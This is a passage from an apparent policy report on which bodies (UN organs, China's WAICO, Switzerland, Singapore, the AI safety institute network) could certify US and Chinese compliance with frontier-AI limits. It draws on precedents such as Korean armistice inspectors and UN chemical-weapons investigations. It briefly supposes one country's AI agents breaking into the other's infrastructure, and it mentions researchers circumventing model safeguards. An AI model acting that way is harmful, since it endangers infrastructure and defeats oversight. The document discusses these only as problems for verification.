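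OpenAI's Sam Altman was less specific. According to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that accountable governments had to shape them, which would require international cooperation. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone.

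Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body. He urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions, and to focus cooperation on sharing best practices. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States nevertheless signed that summit's closing statement, which made no concrete commitment to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

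The White House doesn't object to every UN role in verification. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. But that proposal would use AI to do the checking. A UN certificate that American companies had kept to a training limit would be much closer to the "globalist scheme" that Trump rejected at the General Assembly a year later.

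China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. A government could do all of that without admitting inspectors. Hürriyet Daily News did not report a vote or resolution at the meeting.

### The General Assembly, its scientific panel and the ITU

The General Assembly has 193 members and no veto, so a majority can create a body that the Security Council would block, but a government can still refuse to let that body into its country. In December 2016 the Assembly set up a team to collect evidence of war crimes in Syria. China voted against it, and Bashar al-Assad's government never let the team in. The investigators worked from outside the country with documents, videos and testimony from people who had left. A similar team for AI could gather evidence of undeclared data centres from satellite images, customs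 records and whistleblowers without asking the US or Chinese government for access.

So far the Assembly has chosen to study and discuss AI rather than investigate it. In August 2025 it adopted terms of reference for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on civilian AI. The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, says these initiatives can't lead to binding regulation. Bengio said in July that the world lacks the right national and international governance tools, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

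The United States opposed even this scientific panel. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. A month earlier Trump had ordered the United States out of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the obvious model for the panel.

The panel could still help a certifier choose its tests. WAM (2026) reports that in September the panel released a brief on the risks of losing human control of AI, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with it. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the panel and regulators jointly develop a common testing framework with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. If American and Chinese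 scientists on the panel agreed on a set of danger tests, another organisation could run them.

The ITU could do something similar for equipment. An ITU standard might specify how a sealed network monitor should record and encrypt traffic, so that engineers in both countries could build one and try to break it. Each government has worked with the ITU under a leader from the other country. Zhao Houlin of China led it from 2015 to 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, took over in January 2023. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) describes recurring unofficial talks in which American and Chinese experts work through simulated crises. A draft standard from those experts might do better than one introduced by either government.

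### A roster instead of an inspectorate

The Secretary-General already has a way to investigate one kind of weapon without a standing inspectorate. In 1987 the General Assembly asked him to look into reports of chemical or biological weapons use, and the Security Council endorsed the arrangement in 1988. It works as follows:

1. A member state reports a suspected use.
2. The Secretary-General decides whether to investigate. He doesn't need a Council vote.
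3. He picks a team from a roster of experts whom governments have nominated in advance. Governments also nominate laboratories.
4. The team agrees access with the host country, takes samples and interviews witnesses.
5. Laboratories on the roster analyse the samples, and the Secretary-General reports the findings to member states.

The best-known case is Syria in 2013. The Syrian government asked for an investigation, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced one on 21 March. The UN and the government then argued for months about which sites the team could visit, and it reached Damascus only on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of the city. The team got to the first of those suburbs on 26 August, and in September it reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin. It did not say who had fired the rockets, because its mandate covered only whether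 chemical weapons had been used.

The Assembly could ask the Secretary-General to keep a similar roster of model evaluators, data-centre engineers and satellite-image analysts. Its members would work their ordinary jobs between missions, so their skills would stay current and the UN would not have to match a frontier developer's salaries all year. They would also have some legal protection from the start, because the United States and China are both parties to a 1946 convention that protects experts on UN missions from arrest and seizure of their baggage.

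But a roster is poorly suited to catching a training run in progress. The argument over access in Syria lasted 150 days, long enough for the cluster of 100,000 H200s to finish five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run's records are also easy to delete, whereas soil and blood samples in Syria still contained traces of sarin days after the attack. The investigators there also had a clear rule to apply, since the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons. No such rule exists for AI, so the two governments would have to write one before anybody could investigate a breach.

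The roster's members would also return to their employers after each mission, so someone who had examined an American model might soon be back at a competitor's laboratory. Because governments nominate the experts, an intelligence service could easily have its own people nominated.

### What the Bridgetown summit decided

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. It did not create an institution or a verification system. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that the hosts' closing declaration was a political call, not an agreement. Guterres told reporters at the close that the hosts were calling on member states "to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to FinanzNachrichten's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.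 As quoted in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, he goes further and asks for a framework that states would draw up within a year and support with credible, independent oversight.

The framework is supposed to include independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. But Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that it would not be a treaty or a regulation. It would instead give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, he said, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Chinese and American bodies could easily end up testing only their own countries' models. A shared method would make their results easier to compare, but Washington would still have to rely on Beijing's assurance that the Chinese tests were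 honest.

In September Guterres had urged states to explore an institution that could enable verification, as the Finnish-Norwegian call proposed. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the Bridgetown summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The summit took up the call's request for testing, but the reported plans for the framework don't include an institution to enable verification.

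It's less clear who attended. The meeting was partly online, and advance estimates ranged from 150 participants to more than 250. The United Arab Emirates sent a minister, Noura Al Kaabi, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Head Topics reported beforehand that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that organisers expected Chinese experts, but published accounts of the meeting don't confirm that either came. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

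The summit left out military uses of AI, so even an ambitious framework with the same exclusion would not cover classified work in either country. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and has said he will recommend that his successor pay particular attention to controlling AI.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has also started an AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it there on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote international cooperation and keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair.

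Besides China, the founding signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and several Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists those 37 countries, which include democracies such as Brazil and South Africa but not the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. Three of the founders (South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan) also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, so joining WAICO doesn't mean opposing verification.

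The agreement does not give WAICO inspectors like the IAEA's. Magliveras lists its functions as matching supply with demand among members, helping countries build AI skills, aligning strategies and technical standards, encouraging open-source work, promoting global governance and cooperating with other international organisations. He lists no power to inspect a site, demand data or test a model. The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI.

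WAICO's governing Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a group of evaluators, but that group would need a separate agreement before it could enter any laboratory. The Council decides by consensus where possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, with a quorum of two thirds of all members. If 38 countries belonged, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of them could carry a vote. China has no veto under this rule, but overruling it at that quorum would require 18 governments willing to vote against the organisation's founder and host.

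Magliveras also notes that WAICO may accept money from companies and individuals if its Council approves. Under the agreement, such contributions must not distort the organisation's work. A certifier would need a much stricter rule, because the donors could include the developers it was examining.

WAICO may not legally exist yet. Its founding agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it in November (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*), and the Russian government accepted it on 18 November (Vesti.ru, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (Klerk.ru, 2026) reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so the report may mix up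 the two dates.

### Whether Beijing would admit either body

China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and it has now built an organisation in Shanghai that promises to support the UN. There is little evidence that China would accept inspectors from either body.

The case for the Shanghai-based organisation rests mostly on general statements. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi said that Beijing was ready to act with greater transparency and opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He was presumably objecting to American export controls. Taken at face value, his position would also support a narrow national security exception in any inspection agreement, and American negotiators could hold him to it. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance also proposes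 a system for testing risks and sharing information about threats, but China could do both without letting foreigners into its laboratories.

China has, however, rejected laboratory audits proposed by another UN agency, the World Health Organization (WHO). In early 2021 an international team convened by the WHO spent four weeks in Wuhan studying the origins of Covid-19. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said afterwards that the team had found it difficult to get raw data. When the WHO proposed a further study in July that would include audits of Wuhan laboratories, China's deputy health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan. The WHO had no treaty right to carry out the audits, and it made the request during a public argument about whether China was to blame for the pandemic.

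China lets international inspectors into its chemical plants under a treaty that it helped negotiate and that applies to every member. It seems to accept inspection when the rules are reciprocal and fixed in advance, and to resist it when an agency asks for access after an accusation. Its preference for the UN therefore seems to reflect a concern about who writes the rules. Beijing can often count on support from developing countries in the General Assembly, and the United States has no vote in WAICO. Nobody has publicly offered China a reciprocal agreement under which the UN would inspect both countries' AI programs, so it is unknown how China would respond.

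China would signal its willingness more strongly by proposing that UN experts watch one test for dangerous capabilities at one Chinese developer. Beijing could make this offer without waiting for a treaty, on the condition that the experts also watch an American test under the same terms.

### How they do on the four tests

Neither organisation has the technical competence to certify frontier AI on its own. The UN panel includes leading scientists, but they assess research part-time and don't have a testing laboratory. A roster could provide good evaluators on loan for a few weeks. WAICO was still choosing its leaders in the summer, and SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities. WAICO's best evaluators would probably come from China.

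The UN is more neutral than Washington's speeches suggest. The United States and China are its two largest contributors, with assessed shares of about 22 and 20 per cent of the regular budget, so neither can buy control of it. But either could leave an inspection body short of funds by withholding its contributions. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the WAICO signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). American opponents of a UN certifier would certainly bring that up. WAICO itself has no realistic prospect of seeming neutral in Washington. China hosts it and is one of the two countries it would be certifying, and its signatories include Russia, Iran and Cuba, all under heavy American sanctions.

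Both would also struggle to prevent espionage. The UN Charter forbids UN staff from taking instructions from any government, but governments have never fully respected this rule. Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who ran the UN's economic department until 2017, later told Chinese television that UN officials from China would defend their country's interests on matters of sovereignty and security. For more than thirty years, the United States ran loyalty checks on Americans who worked for the UN. In 2019, hackers broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, and the public learned of it only when journalists obtained an internal report.

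WAICO's location makes the problem worse. Its staff and computers would be in Shanghai, within easy reach of Chinese intelligence, and an American developer might need an export licence to answer WAICO's questions.

The UN has useful immunities and an established way to send experts, but it has no legal authority to enter the US or China without consent. WAICO would have to negotiate its inspection rights from scratch.

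With both governments' consent, experts from a UN roster could watch agreed danger tests and certify that the developer had followed the procedure. This is probably the most useful job a UN body could do soon. To check the training limit, the experts could audit a site's records once a year, but they would have to rely on someone else's monitors the rest of the time. A team appointed by the General Assembly could collect evidence of undeclared data centres from outside, but finding none would be weak evidence that none existed unless the team had access to chip factories' records.

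WAICO could not certify any of the three claims to Washington's satisfaction. But it could take the smaller step of getting its members to require the same danger tests before they buy or deploy a model, much as MacCarthy wants American law to do for foreign open models. American evaluators could then repeat the tests on any model whose weights are public.

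## Switzerland and Singapore as neutral states

A neutral country could do some of a certifier's work without waiting for a UN vote. Switzerland and Singapore are plausible candidates because both have hosted talks between hostile governments, and neither has a frontier developer that would profit from a stolen model. But a neutral state can take on four quite different jobs:

| Job | What the state provides | What Washington and Beijing have to trust |
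|---|---|---|
| Hosting talks | Rooms, visas and police protection | That the host will treat both delegations fairly |
| Hosting a secure facility | A building, power and legal protection for equipment that both sides have checked | That the host won't tamper with the equipment or let anyone else do so |
| Lending staff | Engineers and evaluators who work for someone else's certifier | That these people are competent and won't report to their own government |
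| Certifying in its own name | A signed statement that a claim is true or false | That the host will still tell the truth when one of them threatens it |

The jobs get harder as you go down the table. A government can leave a conference it dislikes, but a certifier's adverse finding is an official accusation that it has to answer. Experience in one job is also little evidence that a state can do the next. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980 and carried messages between the two governments, but without vouching for their contents.

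### Neutral inspectors in Korea

The closest precedent is the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea. The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the fighting between the US-led UN Command and the North Korean and Chinese armies. It also barred both sides from building up their forces, though they could replace departing troops and worn-out weapons one for one.

The Korean armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, and each side nominated two. The UN Command chose Switzerland and Sweden, while the North Koreans and Chinese chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. The North Koreans and Chinese had also proposed the Soviet Union, but the United States refused. The Soviet Union officially met the definition, although its pilots had secretly flown combat missions in the war.

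The inspections worked as follows:

1. Each side could bring in troops and weapons only through five named ports of entry, and had to report what arrived.
2. A team of neutral officers at each of the ten ports compared the arrivals with the reports. Half of each team came from Switzerland and Sweden, and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia.
3. Ten mobile teams were available to investigate suspected violations elsewhere.
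4. The neutral commission, with one senior officer from each of the four countries, reported to a separate military commission on which each side had five officers.

Nobody in this chain could break a tie. The teams were also unequal in practice, because the Polish and Czechoslovak teams brought their own radio trucks, interpreters and cooks. The Swiss and Swedish teams depended on their hosts for vehicles and communications, so in the North they relied on the side they were inspecting.

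South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak officers as communist spies and wanted them out. In August 1955 about 1,500 railway workers and war veterans tried to storm the commission's compound on Wolmi-do, an island at Incheon, and American soldiers held them back with tear gas. The Swiss and Swedes also doubted whether the inspections were even-handed. American commanders believed that the North was bringing in weapons by routes that avoided the inspectors, while Polish and Czechoslovak officers watched American shipments arrive.

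On 31 May 1956 the UN Command told the commission to withdraw its teams from the southern ports. They left on 9 June, and the teams in the North followed within days, ending inspections that had lasted less than three years. In June 1957 the United States announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 it deployed nuclear-armed rockets and artillery in South Korea.

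The commission still exists. North Korea expelled the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, because it thought both countries had stopped being neutral when communism collapsed. Five Swiss and five Swedish representatives remain at the border. They still write reports for North Korea, which ignores them.

### What went wrong with choosing neutrals by bloc

Each side in Korea had two friendly countries on the commission, so neither was likely to be outvoted. The arrangement also made a country's neutrality depend on its alliances, which could change. Governments nevertheless used a similar formula for the commission that supervised the Vietnam ceasefire in 1973. Poland and Hungary represented the communist side, and Canada and Indonesia represented the non-communist side. Canada left after six months.

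A fifth member can break ties. In Korea, a related commission for prisoners who refused to go home had the same four countries plus India as chair, and decided by majority vote. It finished its work in early 1954, though both sides complained about it. But if the other four members always vote with the side they favor, the fifth decides every disputed case. Washington and Beijing would then put all their pressure on one government.

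Friendly inspectors can still be useful if each publishes a separate conclusion. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China has broken the training limit. An inspector from a country friendly to China would report a real breach 30 per cent of the time and a false one 1 per cent of the time. An inspector from a country friendly to the United States would report a real breach 95 per cent of the time and a false one 40 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives Washington's new estimate after each possible report:

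| Inspector's country | After a report of a breach | After a report of no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly to China | 77 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Friendly to the United States | 21 per cent | Less than 1 per cent |

An inspector's findings are most credible when they go against the interests of the inspector's friends. The best inspector to reassure Washington about China is therefore one Washington chose, and the best one to reassure Beijing about the US is one Beijing chose. But an inspector chosen by the other side is also the one a government is most likely to suspect of spying, as Rhee did.

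More officers at the ten ports would not have helped the inspectors in Korea find shipments sent by other routes, and an AI certifier would have the same difficulty with undeclared data centres.

### How far Swiss neutrality goes

The European powers recognised Switzerland's neutrality in 1815. The Hague Conventions of 1907 require a neutral country to stay out of other countries' wars and to keep the combatants from using its territory. These duties apply in wartime, and the United States and China are at peace. The law of neutrality therefore would not prevent Switzerland from joining American export controls on Chinese AI, and whether to join would be a political decision.

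In 2022, Switzerland largely adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. Later that year it offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, but Russia refused, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral. The Swiss government disagreed, but it could not take on the role without Russia's approval, because representing one country in another requires the consent of both.

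On 27 September 2026 Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have barred the country from imposing sanctions on warring states, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. About 70 per cent voted no (The Korea Times, *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation*, 2026). Moscow had urged a yes vote (Business Standard, *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*). Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland would remain neutral and continue to decide on sanctions case by case.

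This flexibility is awkward for a certifier because Beijing could accept a Swiss role in 2027 and find Switzerland applying Western sanctions to Chinese AI companies in 2028. An agreement could reduce the risk by committing Switzerland, while it was certifier, not to join AI-related sanctions against either country without a UN decision. Washington might dislike that condition because it wants allies to join its chip controls, and Switzerland would be unable to.

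American officials have praised Switzerland for taking sides and for hosting talks. In his 2022 State of the Union address, President Joe Biden said that "even Switzerland" had joined the measures against Russia. After trade talks with China in Geneva in May 2025, Bessent thanked the Swiss government and said the venue had made the talks more productive.

Beijing's view of Swiss neutrality has to be inferred from its behaviour. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) quotes Cassis and Swiss newspapers at length but offers no Chinese judgement. China sent officials to Geneva for those trade talks and, in May 2024, for its first intergovernmental talks with the United States on AI. It evidently accepts Switzerland as a host, but that only weakly suggests it would accept a Swiss verdict on a Chinese data centre.

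The two governments may not need a neutral venue much now. Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen during 2026 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A Swiss venue would become more useful if relations worsened and neither leader wanted to travel to the other's country.

### Crypto AG and the Spiez laboratory

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments, and many customers trusted it because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company, and its engineers weakened the machines so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in about 1993, and the CIA remained the owner until about 2018. Journalists revealed the operation in February 2020. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later that year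 found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned the company.

The Soviet Union and China had never been Crypto AG customers, so China probably lost few secrets. Even so, its negotiators could reasonably bring up the affair if anyone proposed a Swiss-made network monitor or a Swiss company to run a joint data centre. The affair shows that equipment isn't necessarily safe because a Swiss company supplies it, though it doesn't show that Swiss inspectors would lie. American and Chinese engineers would have to take the equipment apart, whoever made it.

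Switzerland also has a more encouraging precedent in its government laboratory at Spiez, which analyses samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2018 the laboratory worked on samples from Salisbury, England, where attackers had poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent. Supplying expertise to an international body in this way is close to the job of lending staff.

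The laboratory's reputation also made it a target. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The Dutch government said they had planned to go on to Spiez. The same month Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly cited what he said was a confidential finding by the laboratory to cast doubt on the OPCW's conclusions. An AI evaluator on loan from Switzerland could expect similar treatment from a government that disliked a test result.

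### What Switzerland could contribute technically

Switzerland's technical strength is in its universities and its national supercomputing centre in Lugano. The centre's Alps machine has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation. In September 2025 Swiss researchers released Apertus, an open model that they had trained on Alps. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token:

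6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ limit in the training example. The people who carried out the run know how to operate thousands of chips together, keep training records and recover from interruptions, which would help them audit somebody else's run. Swiss researchers also have a strong record of finding ways around models' safeguards. But Switzerland was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and experience with an open Swiss model differs from testing an American or Chinese developer's best model before release.

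The Swiss government is preparing to host an AI summit in Geneva. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), President Guy Parmelin announced the plan in New Delhi in February 2026, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028. The Geneva summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with an ITU conference. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) quotes Federal Councillor Albert Rösti as calling Geneva "the natural home for this work".

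Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the summit's cost at about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, so she has managed scientists from many rival countries. The published priorities, prosperity and trustworthy AI, don't mention certifying anyone's program. Switzerland could still use the summit to show what a neutral host can do, for example by inviting American and Chinese engineers to attack a prototype network monitor and publish what they find.

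### Singapore's ties to both powers

Singapore is not legally a permanently neutral state. Its leaders say they don't want to choose between the United States and China, but they reserve the right to take a position on particular disputes. In 2022, for instance, Singapore imposed its own sanctions on Russia.

Singapore is better prepared than Switzerland to evaluate models. In 2024 the government named a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute, which has since taken part in joint testing with institutes abroad. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American developers and Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after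 release.

A certifier would need people who can get American and Chinese specialists to agree on the wording of a test. The Singapore Consensus shows that Singapore can bring those specialists together. The document commits no government to anything, however, and agreeing on what to research is much easier than agreeing whether a model has passed. The participants also looked for work that rival developers could share without giving away an advantage, which is a sensible way to choose the first tests.

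Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, wanted countries to find enough common ground on AI evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting "so that competition does not become recklessness", according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). He was speaking on 24 September 2026 at a forum run by Business China, a group that promotes ties between Singapore and China. He thought countries could share credible ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and agree when extra safeguards should apply, without adopting the same regulations. He also compared Singapore's ambitions in AI to its role as a financial centre, where companies from many countries do business with confidence.

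Singapore is the only country from East, South or South-East Asia on The Straits Times' list of the first signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call. The newspaper's *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes it as the only Asian country among them, but the list also includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

Singapore's defence links with Washington are harder to reconcile with neutrality. American forces have used its air and naval bases under a 1990 agreement, which the two governments extended in 2019 for another 15 years. Singapore's pilots train in the United States, and its air force has ordered American F-35 fighters. Singapore also exercises with China's armed forces, but on a much smaller scale. In 2013, Australian newspapers cited documents leaked by Edward Snowden in reporting that Singapore's intelligence service had helped Australia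 and its partners tap undersea cables. Even without those reports, Chinese intelligence officers would have reason to suspect that the United States could gain access to a facility in Singapore.

China has shown it can put pressure on Singapore too. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine of Singapore's armoured vehicles on their way home from a training exercise in Taiwan. China's Foreign Ministry objected to the military contact with Taiwan and told Singapore to respect Beijing's one-China principle. Singapore got the vehicles back after two months.

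### Chip diversion and the November rule

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that the department cited a "higher-than-normal" risk of illegal diversion to China. The concern is about trade through Singapore rather than its diplomacy, but a certifier there would depend on the same customs officers and courts.

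One reason for the rule was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres around South-East Asia. It is accused of diverting chips to China but says its business was lawful. Its former top executive, Alice Huang, is the businesswoman whom American security services suspected of spying. Singapore has barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

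Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed and other firms, but they have not cooperated well. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complains that the US Justice Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation gave little help despite repeated requests, especially about the American server maker Super Micro. If the complaint is fair, Singapore may have been more willing to enforce the law than its reputation in Washington suggests. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's ministries responded to the rule by calling the country a "trusted international business hub" that doesn't condone evasion of other countries' laws.

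The rule puts Singapore in a difficult position with Beijing as well. Its data centres will have to check whether their clients are fronts for companies in China, and the Commerce Department could impose wider restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. China's foreign and commerce ministries both oppose the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Their objection is to American policy, so Beijing's view of Singapore's neutrality also has to be inferred. China has accepted Singapore as a venue before. Xi met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, there in 2015, and the American and Chinese defence ministers met there in 2022. But Beijing could hardly regard Singapore as neutral on chips while its data centres were screening Chinese customers to satisfy Washington.

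### Hosting a secure facility

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a jointly checked data centre with 500 H200s would need about 0.75 megawatts, which either country could easily supply. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* reports that Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, still has 2 megawatts to install on its AI platform for public agencies and researchers. That is enough for about 1,300 H200s.

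Ownership is a bigger problem. Singtel needs an American licence for new chips, but American-owned operators in Singapore are exempt if they report their shipments. The economist Ramkishen Rajan told the newspaper that "two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules". A certifier that rented space from an American operator would get its chips sooner, but Beijing would have to send encrypted training records to an American-controlled building. If Singapore owned the building, Washington could delay the project by leaving its licence application undecided.

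Switzerland is not one of the five countries that the rule added, so a Swiss facility could avoid the new country-wide licence requirement. It would still need Washington's approval to use about 750 H200s or more for work on behalf of Chinese companies. A Swiss law in force since 2008 also lets the government grant immunities to international organisations and certain other international bodies. If these covered the facility, Swiss police could not simply enter the building and seize the machines. Switzerland would be the better choice for the facility, provided that neither its government nor a Swiss company held the only keys.

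A neutral state could also do the simpler job of storing records. The US and China could each deposit hashes of their site declarations and training records in Bern, where Switzerland already keeps the original texts of the Geneva Conventions. Neither government could then change a record unnoticed. Singapore and several other countries could hold copies of the hashes, so nobody would have to rely on Swiss honesty alone. A hash cannot show that the original record was true, so inspectors would still have to compare the records with the chips.

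### Whose evaluators, and whose signature

Singapore could probably contribute most by lending evaluators for the danger-test claim. Its institute has done joint tests, and its officials have experience talking to both sides. Swiss universities could add researchers who are experts in attacking models and auditing training records. A mixed team would still need both governments' permission to see the models.

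Evaluators lent by Singapore or Switzerland could also help after an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if one country's AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how the first government could show that it had not ordered an attack. Denying it over a hotline would not make the denial believable. The evaluators could examine the agents' logs within days and report whether they were consistent with an accident. The developer would have to preserve the logs, and a state that had planned the attack might forge them.

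Certifying in their own names would be much riskier for both countries. In July 2025 Singapore announced that a sophisticated hacking group was attacking its critical infrastructure. Security researchers had linked the group to China, but the government declined to name a country. That was probably prudent, yet as a certifier Singapore would have to name the country responsible, and for a violation that had done it no direct harm. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, and it did not agree to cut the rate to 15 per cent until November. Swiss officials would surely have that in mind if they had to sign a finding against an American developer.

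For the training limit, Switzerland could reasonably sign a narrower statement, such as that the facility's equipment was intact and all 50 sampled records matched. Both governments could check the evidence for it themselves, so threatening the people who signed it would achieve less. Certifying the wider conclusion, that no run at any declared site exceeded the limit, would require inspectors at those sites and a certifier with more protection from retaliation.

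Neither country could certify that the United States or China had no undeclared data centres, because the evidence would come mostly from bigger countries' satellites and intelligence services. Singapore does hold some useful records. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18 per cent of revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 per cent. A certifier tracing missing chips would want to compare the invoices for those sales with customs records from the countries where the chips ended up.

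Singapore could require every large data centre on its territory to report how much computing power American and Chinese companies rent. It could inspect the sites under its own law, without anyone else's permission, and certify the totals to both governments. This would cover part of the gap left by Chinese companies' use of rented machines abroad. The reporting rule would have to treat American and Chinese customers the same way, or Beijing would see the certificate as another American export control. Malaysia and other countries with large data centres would need similar rules, because otherwise a developer could move its work across the border.

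## The network of AI safety institutes

An international network of ten government bodies that test advanced AI includes Singapore's evaluators but none from China. The British and American members have examined frontier models before release, so they already have experience that a UN roster or a Swiss laboratory would have to build.

The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founders were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to advance safety research, help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce harm.

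A year later, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a refocus on long-term priorities, agreed at a meeting in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December 2025. The narrower aim suits a certifier quite well, because a certificate depends on sound measurement. But the network has no treaty or inspectors, and its members have never offered to certify anything jointly.

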